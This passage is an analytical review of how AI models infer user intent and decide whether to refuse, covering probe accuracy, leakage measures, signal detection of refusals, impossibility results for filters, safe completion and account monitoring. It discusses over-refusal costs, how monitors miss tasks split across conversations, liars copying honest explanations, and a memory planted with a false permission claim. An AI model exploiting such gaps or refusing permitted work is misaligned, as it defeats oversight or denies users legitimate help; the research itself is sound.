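Activation probes that detect malicious prompts almost perfectly may be recognising the style of safety tests rather than the style of people with bad intentions. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model, was about 99% accurate on four collections of malicious prompts. Its accuracy fell to between 8% and 24.5% on cleaned versions of the collections, which were made to control for patterns in the wording. The paper's probes had mostly learned ways of phrasing instructions and words that often appear in malicious prompts.

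The result comes from simple probes, and a large model could detect subtler clues. But people can easily change their style once they know it matters. Style also varies for innocent reasons, so a model that treated abrupt or evasive writing as suspicious would make more mistakes with people who happen to write that way.

### When it matters who receives the answer

When an honest user and a malicious one send the same prompt, a model may not need to tell them apart. It can tell everyone when a shop closes, because a thief gains almost nothing from the answer. It can also refuse everyone detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands, and accept that this will disappoint a few legitimate researchers. In both cases, treating everyone the same is the right policy. Being unable to tell users apart is a serious problem only where the answer is valuable to honest users and also gives malicious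 ones substantial help.

How much an answer helps depends partly on what the person already knew. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this as a change in belief. Suppose that knowing the correct answer to some question would be dangerous. If a person gives it probability p₀ before talking to the model and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

Someone guessing among four options has a 0.25 probability of choosing the right one. If the model's reply raises that to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.15, using natural logarithms. For an expert whose probability was already 0.85, the same reply leaks only about 0.05. A reply can therefore be nearly harmless when given to one malicious person and dangerous when given to another, and the prompt may not show which of them is asking. The measure leaves out how harmful the knowledge is and whether the person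 could have found it elsewhere, and a developer would have to consider both.

### Missed intent and missing facts

A model can misjudge a user's purpose because it misses what the request shows, or because the request omits the fact needed to determine that purpose. These two failures can look the same in a test result.

Training can reduce the first failure. Karne's indirect requests are mostly of this kind, since careful readers could recognise the same request in each wording, and retraining a guard greatly improved its recall. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that training classifiers on users' intent improves safety classification. In one version, the classifier writes a sentence about the user's goal before giving a verdict. This makes sense when the prompt reveals the intent. But if a request could serve either a harmful or a harmless purpose, the classifier must still label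 it "harmful" or "safe", and its sentence about the goal can only be a guess.

No amount of training on the text can repair the second failure. Imagine a training set with 100 copies of the cabinet question, two of which carry the label "harmful" because their senders turned out to be snooping on a colleague. A classifier has to give every copy the same probability p of being harmful. With the usual measure of error, its average loss is

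L(p) = −0.02 · log p − 0.98 · log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.02, where it is about 0.098. A larger model or more examples might bring p closer to 0.02, but neither could lower the loss below that minimum or identify the two snoopers. The classifier would have learned how risky the question is on average, which is useful for deciding whether to answer it but not for judging any particular sender.

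One way to tell the failures apart is to show the request to several careful people and ask what the sender wants. If they agree, the prompt contains evidence of the purpose that the model missed and could probably be trained to recognize. If they ask whose cabinet it is, the prompt lacks the fact needed to answer. Many requests will fall in between, with some evidence of the purpose but not enough to settle it.

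Both failures can occur in one conversation. In the bulk-mail case, the conversation did not show where the addresses really came from, but a better model might have given more weight to the evidence against the operator's story. The missing fact may exist elsewhere, such as in the account's history, in which case the remedy is to give it to the model.

A developer who assumes that every failure comes from misreading the prompt may keep adding harmful examples to the training data. The model may learn from them to recognise requests whose purpose is readable, but where honest people send the same words, it can only learn to refuse everyone more often.

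### Discriminability and response criterion

If a model refuses more harmful requests after some change, it may have become better at telling them from safe ones, or just more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each request gives the model evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when this evidence passes a threshold. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve for safe requests and another, with a higher average, for unsafe ones. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, discriminability, written d', is the distance between the two averages in units of the curves' spread. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

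Researchers can't see these curves, but they can estimate both numbers from refusals. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(FA) ]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d' means better separation, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily. If honest and malicious users send identical text, a text-only rule must refuse both groups at the same rate. H then equals FA and d' is zero for any model, so only c can be chosen.

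Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures to study the effects of system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking about unclear ones. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity, from a vague statement of the priority to detailed rules with a default for doubtful cases, and tested 13 models on the same requests under different prompts.

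The instructions mainly changed how ready the models were to refuse, which is measured by c and is greater when c is lower. Average c was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models showed a drop. After accounting for differences between models and levels of clarity, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% of the remaining variation in d', the measure of discriminability. Clearer instructions lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but had no significant effect on d', which stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. d' varied far more between models, from 0.98 to 4.08.

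The formulas also work in reverse, so one can calculate what these numbers mean for users:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ is the inverse of z. The first row of the table uses the averages for prompts that favoured answering. The second row changes only c, and the third shows what better discrimination could do instead.

| Setting | d' | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
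|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that favour answering | 2.46 | 0.553 | 75% | 3.7% |
| Same d', criterion from prompts that favour refusing | 2.46 | 0.302 | 82% | 6.3% |
| Higher d', same rate of false refusals as the first row | 3.00 | 0.283 | 89% | 3.7% |

Lowering c catches more unsafe requests but also turns away more honest users. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, moving from the first row to the second would stop about seven more of them and wrongly refuse about 250 more safe ones. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Gupta and Tanwisuth don't give an average d' for the prompts that favoured refusing, so the second row assumes it stayed at 2.46. Averages over 13 models also may not describe any one of them.

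The figures for the most advanced models are also unreliable. Ten open models received 850 requests each, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 because of cost. The 28 requests that all the models shared included 20 safe and eight unsafe ones, so a different result on one unsafe request could change H by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's d' of 4.08 is the highest in the study, but a ranking based on so few requests means little. The finding about system prompts is more reliable because it also held when Gupta and Tanwisuth analysed the ten open models alone.

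Their scoring also has limits. A small language model labelled the replies, and its labels matched a human rater's on 72 of 105. It agreed on only five of the 27 replies that the rater considered safe help. The signal detection analysis treats all replies except refusals alike, so a careful partial answer to an unsafe request lowers H as much as a fully harmful one.

A high d' on these requests also doesn't show that a model can judge purpose in harder cases. The requests came from HarmBench and XSTest, where each one could be labeled safe or unsafe from its text. A model could have a d' of 4 on such a test and zero on requests that honest and malicious people word identically.

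Training a new model can improve discriminability (d'), at least on some tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents know when to abstain from a task. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d' rose from 1.37 to 1.78, but c also rose, from 0.13 to 0.47, meaning the newer model was more willing to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d' hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Someone who looked only at how often the DeepSeek models abstained might have mistaken this greater willingness to act for a change in judgment.

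The standard formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for cases where they don't. Unequal spread may matter for refusals, because harmful requests range from blunt demands to faint hints and could vary more than safe ones. If so, moving the threshold alone can change the calculated d', so small differences in d' deserve little weight.

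### Why most flags can be wrong

When malicious requests are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even at 90% recall, as the earlier example showed. Indirect wording makes this worse. The best text guard in Karne's study caught 55% of the indirect requests that the model answered, with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. If those rates applied to a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious, the guard would flag 550 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones, and miss the other 450. Only about 5% of its flags would be right. The malicious share is invented because the true share is unknown and differs between services.

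In general, if π is the share of requests that are malicious, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = π · r / [ π · r + (1 − π) · f ]

The result depends heavily on the invented share, as the table shows for the same guard and a million requests.

| Malicious share | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
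| 1 in 100 | 5,500 | 9,900 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 550 | 9,990 | 5.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55 | 9,999 | 0.5% |

A flag from this guard is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of malice by 55, far more than the role claim in the earlier example did. But when the odds start at 1 to 999, the guard still flags about 18 harmless requests for every malicious one. For half of its flags to be right at those starting odds, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.055% with no loss of recall. Wybitul cites a figure of around 0.5% for queries wrongly refused by Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters. At that rate, a service would still turn away about 5,000 harmless requests in a million.

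Better training could improve both recall and the false positive rate, but the overlap in wording between malicious and harmless requests limits how much. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 malicious requests reveal their purpose and the other 200 match the wording of 20,000 harmless ones. A perfect classifier could flag the 800 without any false positives, but to catch the other 200 it would also have to flag all 20,000 harmless requests.

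### Formal limits on filtering

Some computer scientists have tried to prove that filters must fail. Their results are related to the identical-text argument, but they rest on stronger assumptions and are easy to overstate.

*Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a certain way. A filter that had to judge whether any piece of code was malicious would face this problem. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not technically apply to real machines. It also concerns every possible program, so a filter could still be right about nearly all the code that people actually send.

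Their second result concerns filters on a model's answers, and it does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can undo. A harmless-looking answer could then stand for a forbidden one, so a filter would have to block every answer to be sure of blocking every forbidden meaning. As in the identical-text argument, the same text can have two meanings, and the filter lacks the information needed to tell them apart. Glukhov and colleagues say that existing models may not meet the first assumption, and they don't prove a similar result for filters on requests.

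Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do prove one for requests. They show that for some models, no filter of a certain kind can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof has four main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
- It cannot see the model's internal workings when it is in use.
- Innocent users can send a great many different prompts.
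- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are mathematical problems that are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once.

Most cryptographers would find the last assumption reasonable, and the first describes many real guards, which are smaller than the models they protect to limit delay and cost. But the theorem shows only that such a model can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model is like this, or how often a filter would fail on ordinary traffic. It also doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model or monitors that read the model's activations, though such monitors can still fail for other reasons, as the probes in Karne's study did.

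*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later published version, answers the complaint about contrived models. An outside body that imposes a filter may not know how a given model works, so its filter has to work for all of them, and a single exception defeats the guarantee. This is a good reply for a regulator who wants certainty, but it has less force for a company that filters its own model, knows how the model was trained and would accept a low failure rate.

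Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters on answers, which covers even filters with more computing time than the model. It assumes that neither the filter nor the model has access to the true measure of harm. That assumption might hold for a complicated business plan whose bad effects appear only later, but it doesn't hold for an answer that any informed reader would recognise as dangerous.

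These theorems differ from the cabinet example. In Ball's result for requests, the harmful purpose is in the text, but a fast filter can't extract it in time, so more computing power would help. In the cabinet example, the purpose isn't in the text, so even a filter with unlimited time couldn't find it. Showing this takes no cryptography, because two people can type the same sentence for different purposes.

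Ball and colleagues' theorems rule out a guarantee for every model under certain conditions, but a filter without a guarantee may still stop most misuse. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), written for a general audience, went further than the theorems in claiming that filtered systems "can never be completely safe".

The result that bears most directly on honest users is in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Glukhov and colleagues ask what it would cost to guarantee that expected leakage stays below a limit ε, even for the person who would learn the most. One method is to give the real answer with probability t and otherwise return nothing, where

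t = min( ε / worst-case leakage, 1 )

Suppose the worst-case leakage is 1.15, as it was for the person guessing among four options, and the provider allows 0.23. Then t is 0.2, so honest users also get a real answer only one time in five. If an empty reply is worthless to them, they lose 80% of the benefit. Leakage can also add up over separate conversations. To keep the same total over ten independent conversations, the provider would have to cut the limit for each one to 0.023, and t would fall to 0.02.

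Randomly returning nothing is a crude defence, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every method that meets the guarantee. Honest users who want to learn exactly what a malicious user wants to learn can gain very little. The limit is looser for honest users who want something else, or when the answer mainly supports conclusions that are safe for anyone to reach. A provider could therefore still tell the owner of a locked cabinet to ask the office manager for the spare key, which may solve the problem without teaching anyone to open a lock.

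## How to answer when the purpose is unclear

Suppose two people type "open filing cabinet without key". One owns the cabinet and the other wants to read a colleague's file. A model that can't tell their purposes apart could tell everyone to ask the office manager for the spare key, refuse, ask what the user is trying to do, or give a general answer that leaves out the working details. The table shows what each response would mean for the two people.

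| Response | What the model writes | What the owner gets | What the snooper gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | That it can't help with opening locks | Nothing | Nothing, unless another attempt works |
| Question | "Whose cabinet is it?" | Help, after one more message | Help, after one lie |
| General answer | How cabinet locks work and why they tend to be weak | Some background, with the drawer still shut | An idea of where to start |
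| Recast answer | How to get back in through whoever keeps the spare keys, or through a locksmith | An open drawer, perhaps tomorrow | Advice that means explaining themselves to someone |

If someone asks how to open a locked filing cabinet, the model should probably just explain, because caution isn't worth the trouble. How it answers matters more if the lock protects a hospital's controlled drugs.

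In a recast answer, the model replaces the task with a safer one that would serve most honest users, then answers that one in full. Here it replaces "open this lock" with "get back into a cabinet you are responsible for". The model needs to choose the new task with some care, because advice to order a replacement key using the number on the lock is concrete and sounds innocent but would help the snooper as well as the owner.

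Some refusals are also more useful than others. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the reply towards an explanation and safer alternatives. If the alternative is good enough, such a refusal serves nearly the same purpose as a recast answer.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

Safe completion, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains a model to choose between such responses by considering what the answer would enable. In the first of two stages that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model sees a prompt together with the written safety policy, reasons about the policy and drafts a reply. A second model discards unsafe drafts, and the model in training learns to produce the remaining ones without seeing the policy. It learns to answer harmless questions fully, to give general guidance without working details when the content is restricted, and to refuse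 with a reason and alternatives when it can't safely help with any part of the request.

In the second stage the model writes its own replies, and two graders score each one. The reward is

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores h = 1 and s = 0. It earns nothing. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe and useful alternative with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The alternative can score well because helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a better route to the user's goal. The formula has no term for what the user intended.

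Multiplying the scores can still favor a reply that slightly breaches the policy. The breach lowers s but not to zero, so a reply with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would earn 0.7 and beat the fully safe alternative. How often this happens depends on how harshly the safety grader marks small breaches.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now whether a reply gives "meaningful facilitation", which means that it would materially lower the barrier to harm, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse a user who clearly states a harmful aim, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. A user can therefore still gain something by hiding a harmful aim, but under this policy they should get only the general answer.

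Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The first used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The second compared GPT-5 with o3, which had learned to refuse. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models also differed in many ways besides their safety training. The results were published in August 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced both o3 and GPT-5.

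Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts without knowing which model had written them. For the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The remaining unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

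Some of the gain in usefulness comes from how the automatic graders scored it. On their four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and a concrete alternative scores 3. Replacing refusals with polite explanations therefore raises the score even if the user still can't do what they wanted. This probably explains much of the increase of more than a full point on malicious prompts.

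### The companies' written rules

In its previous Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow instructions from users and developers, except in categories that called for refusal or safe completion. Models were supposed to identify when an action depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model running inside another company's product cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. In that setting, it may be unclear whether a claim comes from a user or the developer.

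The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. This could help an honest user who explained their work last week. But a memory is only as reliable as its source, and one fraud operator in the Talos logs had stored a false claim of permission in the assistant's memory so that the assistant would rely on it.

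The new text warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. For unclear requests, it adds the option of offering safer alternatives. Mowshowitz approves of much of this but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which include ambiguous dual-use requests.

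Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them, since it usually can't verify who is asking. Some help is so dangerous that Claude should withhold it even if only one sender in a million would misuse it. If the potential harm is slight, Claude may still have good reason to answer even when most senders mean harm. This approach amounts to comparing P(M) · D with P(H) · B, and it doesn't require Claude to identify the one bad sender.

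Under the constitution, a user's unverified reasons can make Claude more or less willing to help. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify more latitude about medication doses, but Claude should remember that people also pose as doctors to get around its rules. When Claude holds something back, it should not present a weakened answer as its best work. This matters when Claude gives only a general answer, because an honest user who knows that a detail is missing can look for it elsewhere.

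Both companies want something between refusal and full help for most unclear requests, and both keep firm limits for the gravest harms. They differ more in how they reach a decision. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier for an outsider to check, but a model with good judgment might handle cases the rules don't cover.

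Neither document shows what models do in practice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. Those were older models, and most of the statements did not concern misuse.

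### One task with three purposes

OpenSafeIntent, published in July 2026, tests something closer to the problem. Uppaal and colleagues put the benign, dual-use and malicious versions of its 115 tasks to 20 models. They also wrote four rewordings of every dual-use prompt, which brought the total to 805 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each reply for helpfulness and harm. Uppaal and colleagues converted the harm grade to S, which is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, and the helpfulness grade to H, between 0 and 1. The utility of a reply is then

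U = S · H

so an unsafe reply has no utility however helpful it is. Four measures summarise a model's results:

- Mean safety is the share of all replies that are safe.
- Triplet safety is the share of tasks for which the replies to all three versions are safe.
- Mean utility is the average of U over all three versions.
- Worst-case utility takes the lower U of the benign and dual-use versions of each task, then averages over tasks.

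Mean safety doesn't show whether a model's failures are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. If a model gives 30 unsafe replies to 100 tasks in three versions each, its mean safety is 90%. Its triplet safety, the share of tasks with safe replies to all three versions, is 70% if the failures come from 30 different tasks and 90% if they come from all three versions of the same ten tasks. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, so its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks.

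GPT-5.4 also had the highest mean utility, at 0.56, compared with an average of 0.42 over all models. Malicious prompts lower these figures because they leave little room for safe help, but even on dual-use prompts the average was only 0.48. Most of the lost utility came from unsafe replies, which scored zero, rather than from excessive caution. When a model's replies to the benign and dual-use versions of a task were both safe, utility was only 0.04 lower for the dual-use version.

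Models did best on triplet safety when asked for a plan or a procedure, and considerably worse when asked to explain something or to troubleshoot. They may have learned to be careful with anything that looks like a recipe. An explanation doesn't look like one, but someone can still learn from it how a thing works and where it fails.

### General answers and recast answers

The same weakness showed up when Uppaal and colleagues sorted the replies to dual-use prompts by type. Outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

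| Type of reply | Share of replies | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the requested topic | 22% | 58% |
| Request recast as a safer task, with a concrete answer | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. This casts doubt on the idea that a model can make a risky answer safe by removing the steps. In the cabinet example, a general account of why cheap locks fail contains no instructions, but the snooper can still learn from it what to try. A recast answer about spare keys is more specific but helps the snooper less.

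The models chose the type of reply themselves, however, so the table doesn't show what would happen if a developer made them recast every request. They may have answered directly when a prompt looked fairly harmless and given general answers when it looked bad, which could explain why general answers came out worse. Some requests may also have no useful safer version. And the definition of a recast answer includes turning the request into a safer task, which partly accounts for the low rate of harm. A better test would have the same model answer the same prompts in each way. The gap between 58% and 19% is still large enough that developers shouldn't treat a lack of procedural detail as proof of safety.

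Recasting also fails often enough to matter. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 34 unsafe replies in every 100, of which about ten were recast answers.

Small changes in wording also affected whether replies were safe. Uppaal and colleagues compared the replies to five wordings of each dual-use prompt. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of the tasks and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the other 25%, safety depended on the wording. So a user who tried all five wordings would get at least one unsafe reply on nearly half of the tasks.

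Some of that variation may come from chance rather than wording, because most of the models ran at their default settings, which include some randomness. Uppaal and colleagues do not report sending the same wording several times to measure how much the replies varied by chance. The gap in helpfulness between the most and least useful safe replies to the same task averaged 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an honest user of Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have had more to gain from rephrasing.

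### Failures to notice and failures to act

A model may reply unsafely because it failed to detect the risk, or because it detected the risk and went ahead anyway. To separate the two, Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and showed them to the model again without its replies. For each prompt, they asked whether the right response was an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. They counted the original reply as a failure of detection if the model chose an unrestricted answer, and as a failure of execution if it chose either of the others, since the model could identify that the prompt needed care.

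Both kinds of failure were common, and the mix varied between models even when their overall rates of unsafe replies were similar. GPT-5.4's failures were more often failures of execution. That fits its safe-completion training, which may have taught it what kind of answer to give but not how to keep to it throughout a long reply.

The two failures probably need different remedies. A model that doesn't identify the risk needs better examples of risky requests, while one that identifies it but doesn't follow its chosen strategy might do better if it checked its draft before answering. But the test may overstate how often the second failure occurs, because asking a model to choose a response strategy hints that the request needs care, and an ordinary user's prompt doesn't include that hint.

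### How far to trust the grader

All of these figures depend on an automated grader, which was least accurate on dual-use prompts, the ones that matter most here. Four computer science students scored Llama 3.3's replies to 120 prompts, and Uppaal and colleagues compared the grader's scores with theirs. Over all prompts, the grader's average error on the four-point harm scale was 0.38, close to the 0.36 by which one student typically differed from the others. On dual-use prompts, its error was 0.78, compared with 0.56 for a student. Nearly all of that error came from underrating harm, which the grader scored 0.71 points lower than the students did on average.

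The true rates of unsafe dual-use replies could therefore be higher than the published ones. The check covered only one model's replies, so it is hard to say how much higher, or whether the error was the same for general and recast answers. The students were not specialists in poisons or fraud, so they could have missed dangers that an expert would see. Small differences between models also deserve little weight, because GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and came first on utility, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own replies as well as the other models'.

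### Asking the user

A model can ask a clarifying question to try to learn the missing fact instead of responding without it. The best evidence on what happens once users explain themselves comes from *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), which started with 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media turns out to be taking a marketing course. A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 models.

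For each request, Zheng and colleagues drew up a checklist of harmless facts the user needed, about 18 on average. They measured usefulness as the share of the list the model supplied by the end of the conversation. A grader also scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a conversation counted as harmful if any reply scored 4 or higher. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Need met by first reply | Need met if purpose stated at once | Need met after explanations | Harmful first replies | Conversations with a harmful reply, after explanations |
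|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 9% | 65% |

Every model became much more useful once the user explained, so the first replies had left out things that the model knew and could safely have said. Every model also produced more harmful conversations. Part of that increase is due to length, because each additional reply is another chance to fail. GPT-5.4's average score for its worst reply rose from 1.4 to 2.1 when users added no explanation, and to 2.7 when they did.

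Explaining the purpose in a follow-up raised usefulness about as much as asking the question again with the purpose included, but increased harm less than half as much. Arguing with the refusal made replies less useful without making them safer. Once users had explained themselves, conversations that began with a firm refusal ended up about as harmful as those in which the model had helped from the start.

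Stating the purpose at the start worked nearly as well as explaining it over several rounds. With this approach, GPT-5.4 met 63% of the need with an average harm score of only 1.6. This hints that a model might do better to ask about the purpose early and then write one considered reply than to concede a little each round. Zheng and colleagues didn't test that, since their users volunteered the explanations and the models didn't have to ask. The comparison also favours the single reply because it is measured against the worst of several.

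The simulated users were all honest, but a dishonest user could type the same sentences, and a model that has only the text would answer the same way. The last column of the table therefore also shows roughly what a liar could get by copying an honest person's explanation. A liar who steered the conversation towards the dangerous part might get more.

Asking users their purpose does little to identify such people. Suppose 1,000 people type the cabinet request, 20 of them snoopers, and the model asks each of them what they are trying to do. Five snoopers give themselves away or give up, 15 lie, and 30 of the 980 honest users don't reply. Snoopers were 2% of those who made the request and are about 1.6% of those who answer the question. That change is too small to justify giving out anything much more dangerous than before. The question can still improve the answer for the 950 honest users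 who replied, since some may need a locksmith, a spare key or a new lock.

So asking is most useful when the reply would change which safe answer is best. An open question such as "What happened to the key?" works better than "Is it your cabinet?", because a liar can easily see which answer to the second will work. The reply also gives the model something to compare with later messages. In the Talos logs, for example, the home network turned out to involve nearly 2,000 televisions.

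### What professionals lose

A drawback of judging answers instead of users is that a security tester who honestly needs a working demonstration of a flaw gets the same general guidance as everyone else.

The studies probably understate this loss of helpfulness. OpenAI's graders could give a concrete alternative three points out of four, and its human reviewers were comparing answers to other people's questions. Neither group would necessarily notice that the user had asked specifically to get the missing detail. The drop of only 0.04 in Uppaal's data is probably also too small, because the grader underrated helpfulness on both kinds of prompt, and by more on benign prompts than on dual-use ones.

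Refusal training also hindered professionals, as the student defenders in Campbell's study found, and a partial answer is usually better than none. Judging answers also lets a developer weigh the harm and benefit of each detail separately. In the hospital example, knowing whom to call at night greatly helps a nurse who is locked out of the drug cabinet but is of almost no use to a thief. A technique for defeating the lock would help the thief a great deal and add little for the nurse, who could have made the call. A model that had to answer in full or refuse would have to give both pieces of information or neither.

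Safe completion works well when the useful part of an answer can be separated from the dangerous part, as it can for many everyday requests. It doesn't work for the security tester, whose client wants proof that the flaw is real. Explaining how to repair the flaw doesn't provide that proof, and Glukhov's theorem implies that no limited answer will suffice if the tester wants to learn exactly what an attacker wants to learn. A developer can tell the model that it is serving professionals, but such instructions mostly change how readily models refuse. The objection is right about these users, and it would be better to give them fuller access once someone has checked who they are. A tester who can't get that access gets little more from safe completion than a polite refusal.

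## Evidence from outside the prompt

Someone who says they are a security tester and needs a working demonstration of a flaw should get one if the claim is true and the client has agreed to the test. The request can't prove either fact, but an AI company may be able to confirm them from other sources. The table lists five places to look for this evidence, again using the example of the locked filing cabinet.

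| Source | Missing fact it can supply | In the cabinet request | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | A purpose that comes out later, or a contradiction | The user goes on to ask how to hide any sign of having opened the drawer | Anything the user never mentions |
| Account history | Earlier tasks that fit together | Last week the same account asked how to find out when a colleague would be away | What the user did on other accounts |
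| Checks on actions | What an agent is working on | An agent ordering a spare key finds someone else's name in the office register | Why the user wants the key |
| Identity check | Profession or employer | The user really is a locksmith | Whether the owner has agreed |
| Proof of ownership | Permission over one particular thing | The receipt for the cabinet is in the user's name | What the user does with the technique later |

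### Linking what one user asks over time

Conversation history is the easiest evidence to use, because the model already has it. A monitor that scores each message separately ignores this evidence. In the Talos case of the home network, rescoring the whole conversation when the 2,000 televisions came up could have stopped the repairs, though not the first version of the tool.

Account history can connect sessions that the user kept apart. One simple method is to count how many of an account's conversations a monitor flags. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of harmless conversations and 55% of recognisably harmful ones, and every account has 100 conversations. If the monitor's errors are independent, the results are as follows.

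| Account | Chance of at least one flag | Chance of at least five flags |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 63% | 0.3% |
| Malicious, with 10 recognisably harmful conversations | Over 99% | 85% |
| Malicious, with 10 disguised pieces of a task, each flagged 5% of the time | 76% | 1.3% |

Acting on a single flag would affect most honest accounts. Waiting for five flags works far better than judging one conversation at a time, but only if the harmful conversations are recognisable. It catches almost none of the users who split a task well.

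Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. A monitor that wrongly flags one of a security tester's conversations will probably wrongly flag the next one too, so the honest accounts with five flags would mostly belong to professionals.

To catch split work, a monitor has to judge the pieces together. In odds, the calculation is

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

where each LR is the likelihood ratio of one piece. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is malicious, and that each of four pieces is three times as likely to come from a malicious account as from an honest one. Together they seem to multiply the odds by 81, which gives a 7.5% chance of malice. But the formula assumes that honest users who ask for one piece are no more likely to ask for the others, and a testing company may need all four. If 20% of malicious accounts and 1% of honest ones ask for the full set, the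 true ratio is 20 and the chance of malice is about 2%. That might justify a closer look, but not a ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic (through its *Cyber Verification Program*) both give vetted security workers fuller access and monitor how they use it. Neither company's programme pages list a recall or false positive rate for this monitoring, so it's hard to say which row of the table fits it best.

### What an agent touches, and who owns it

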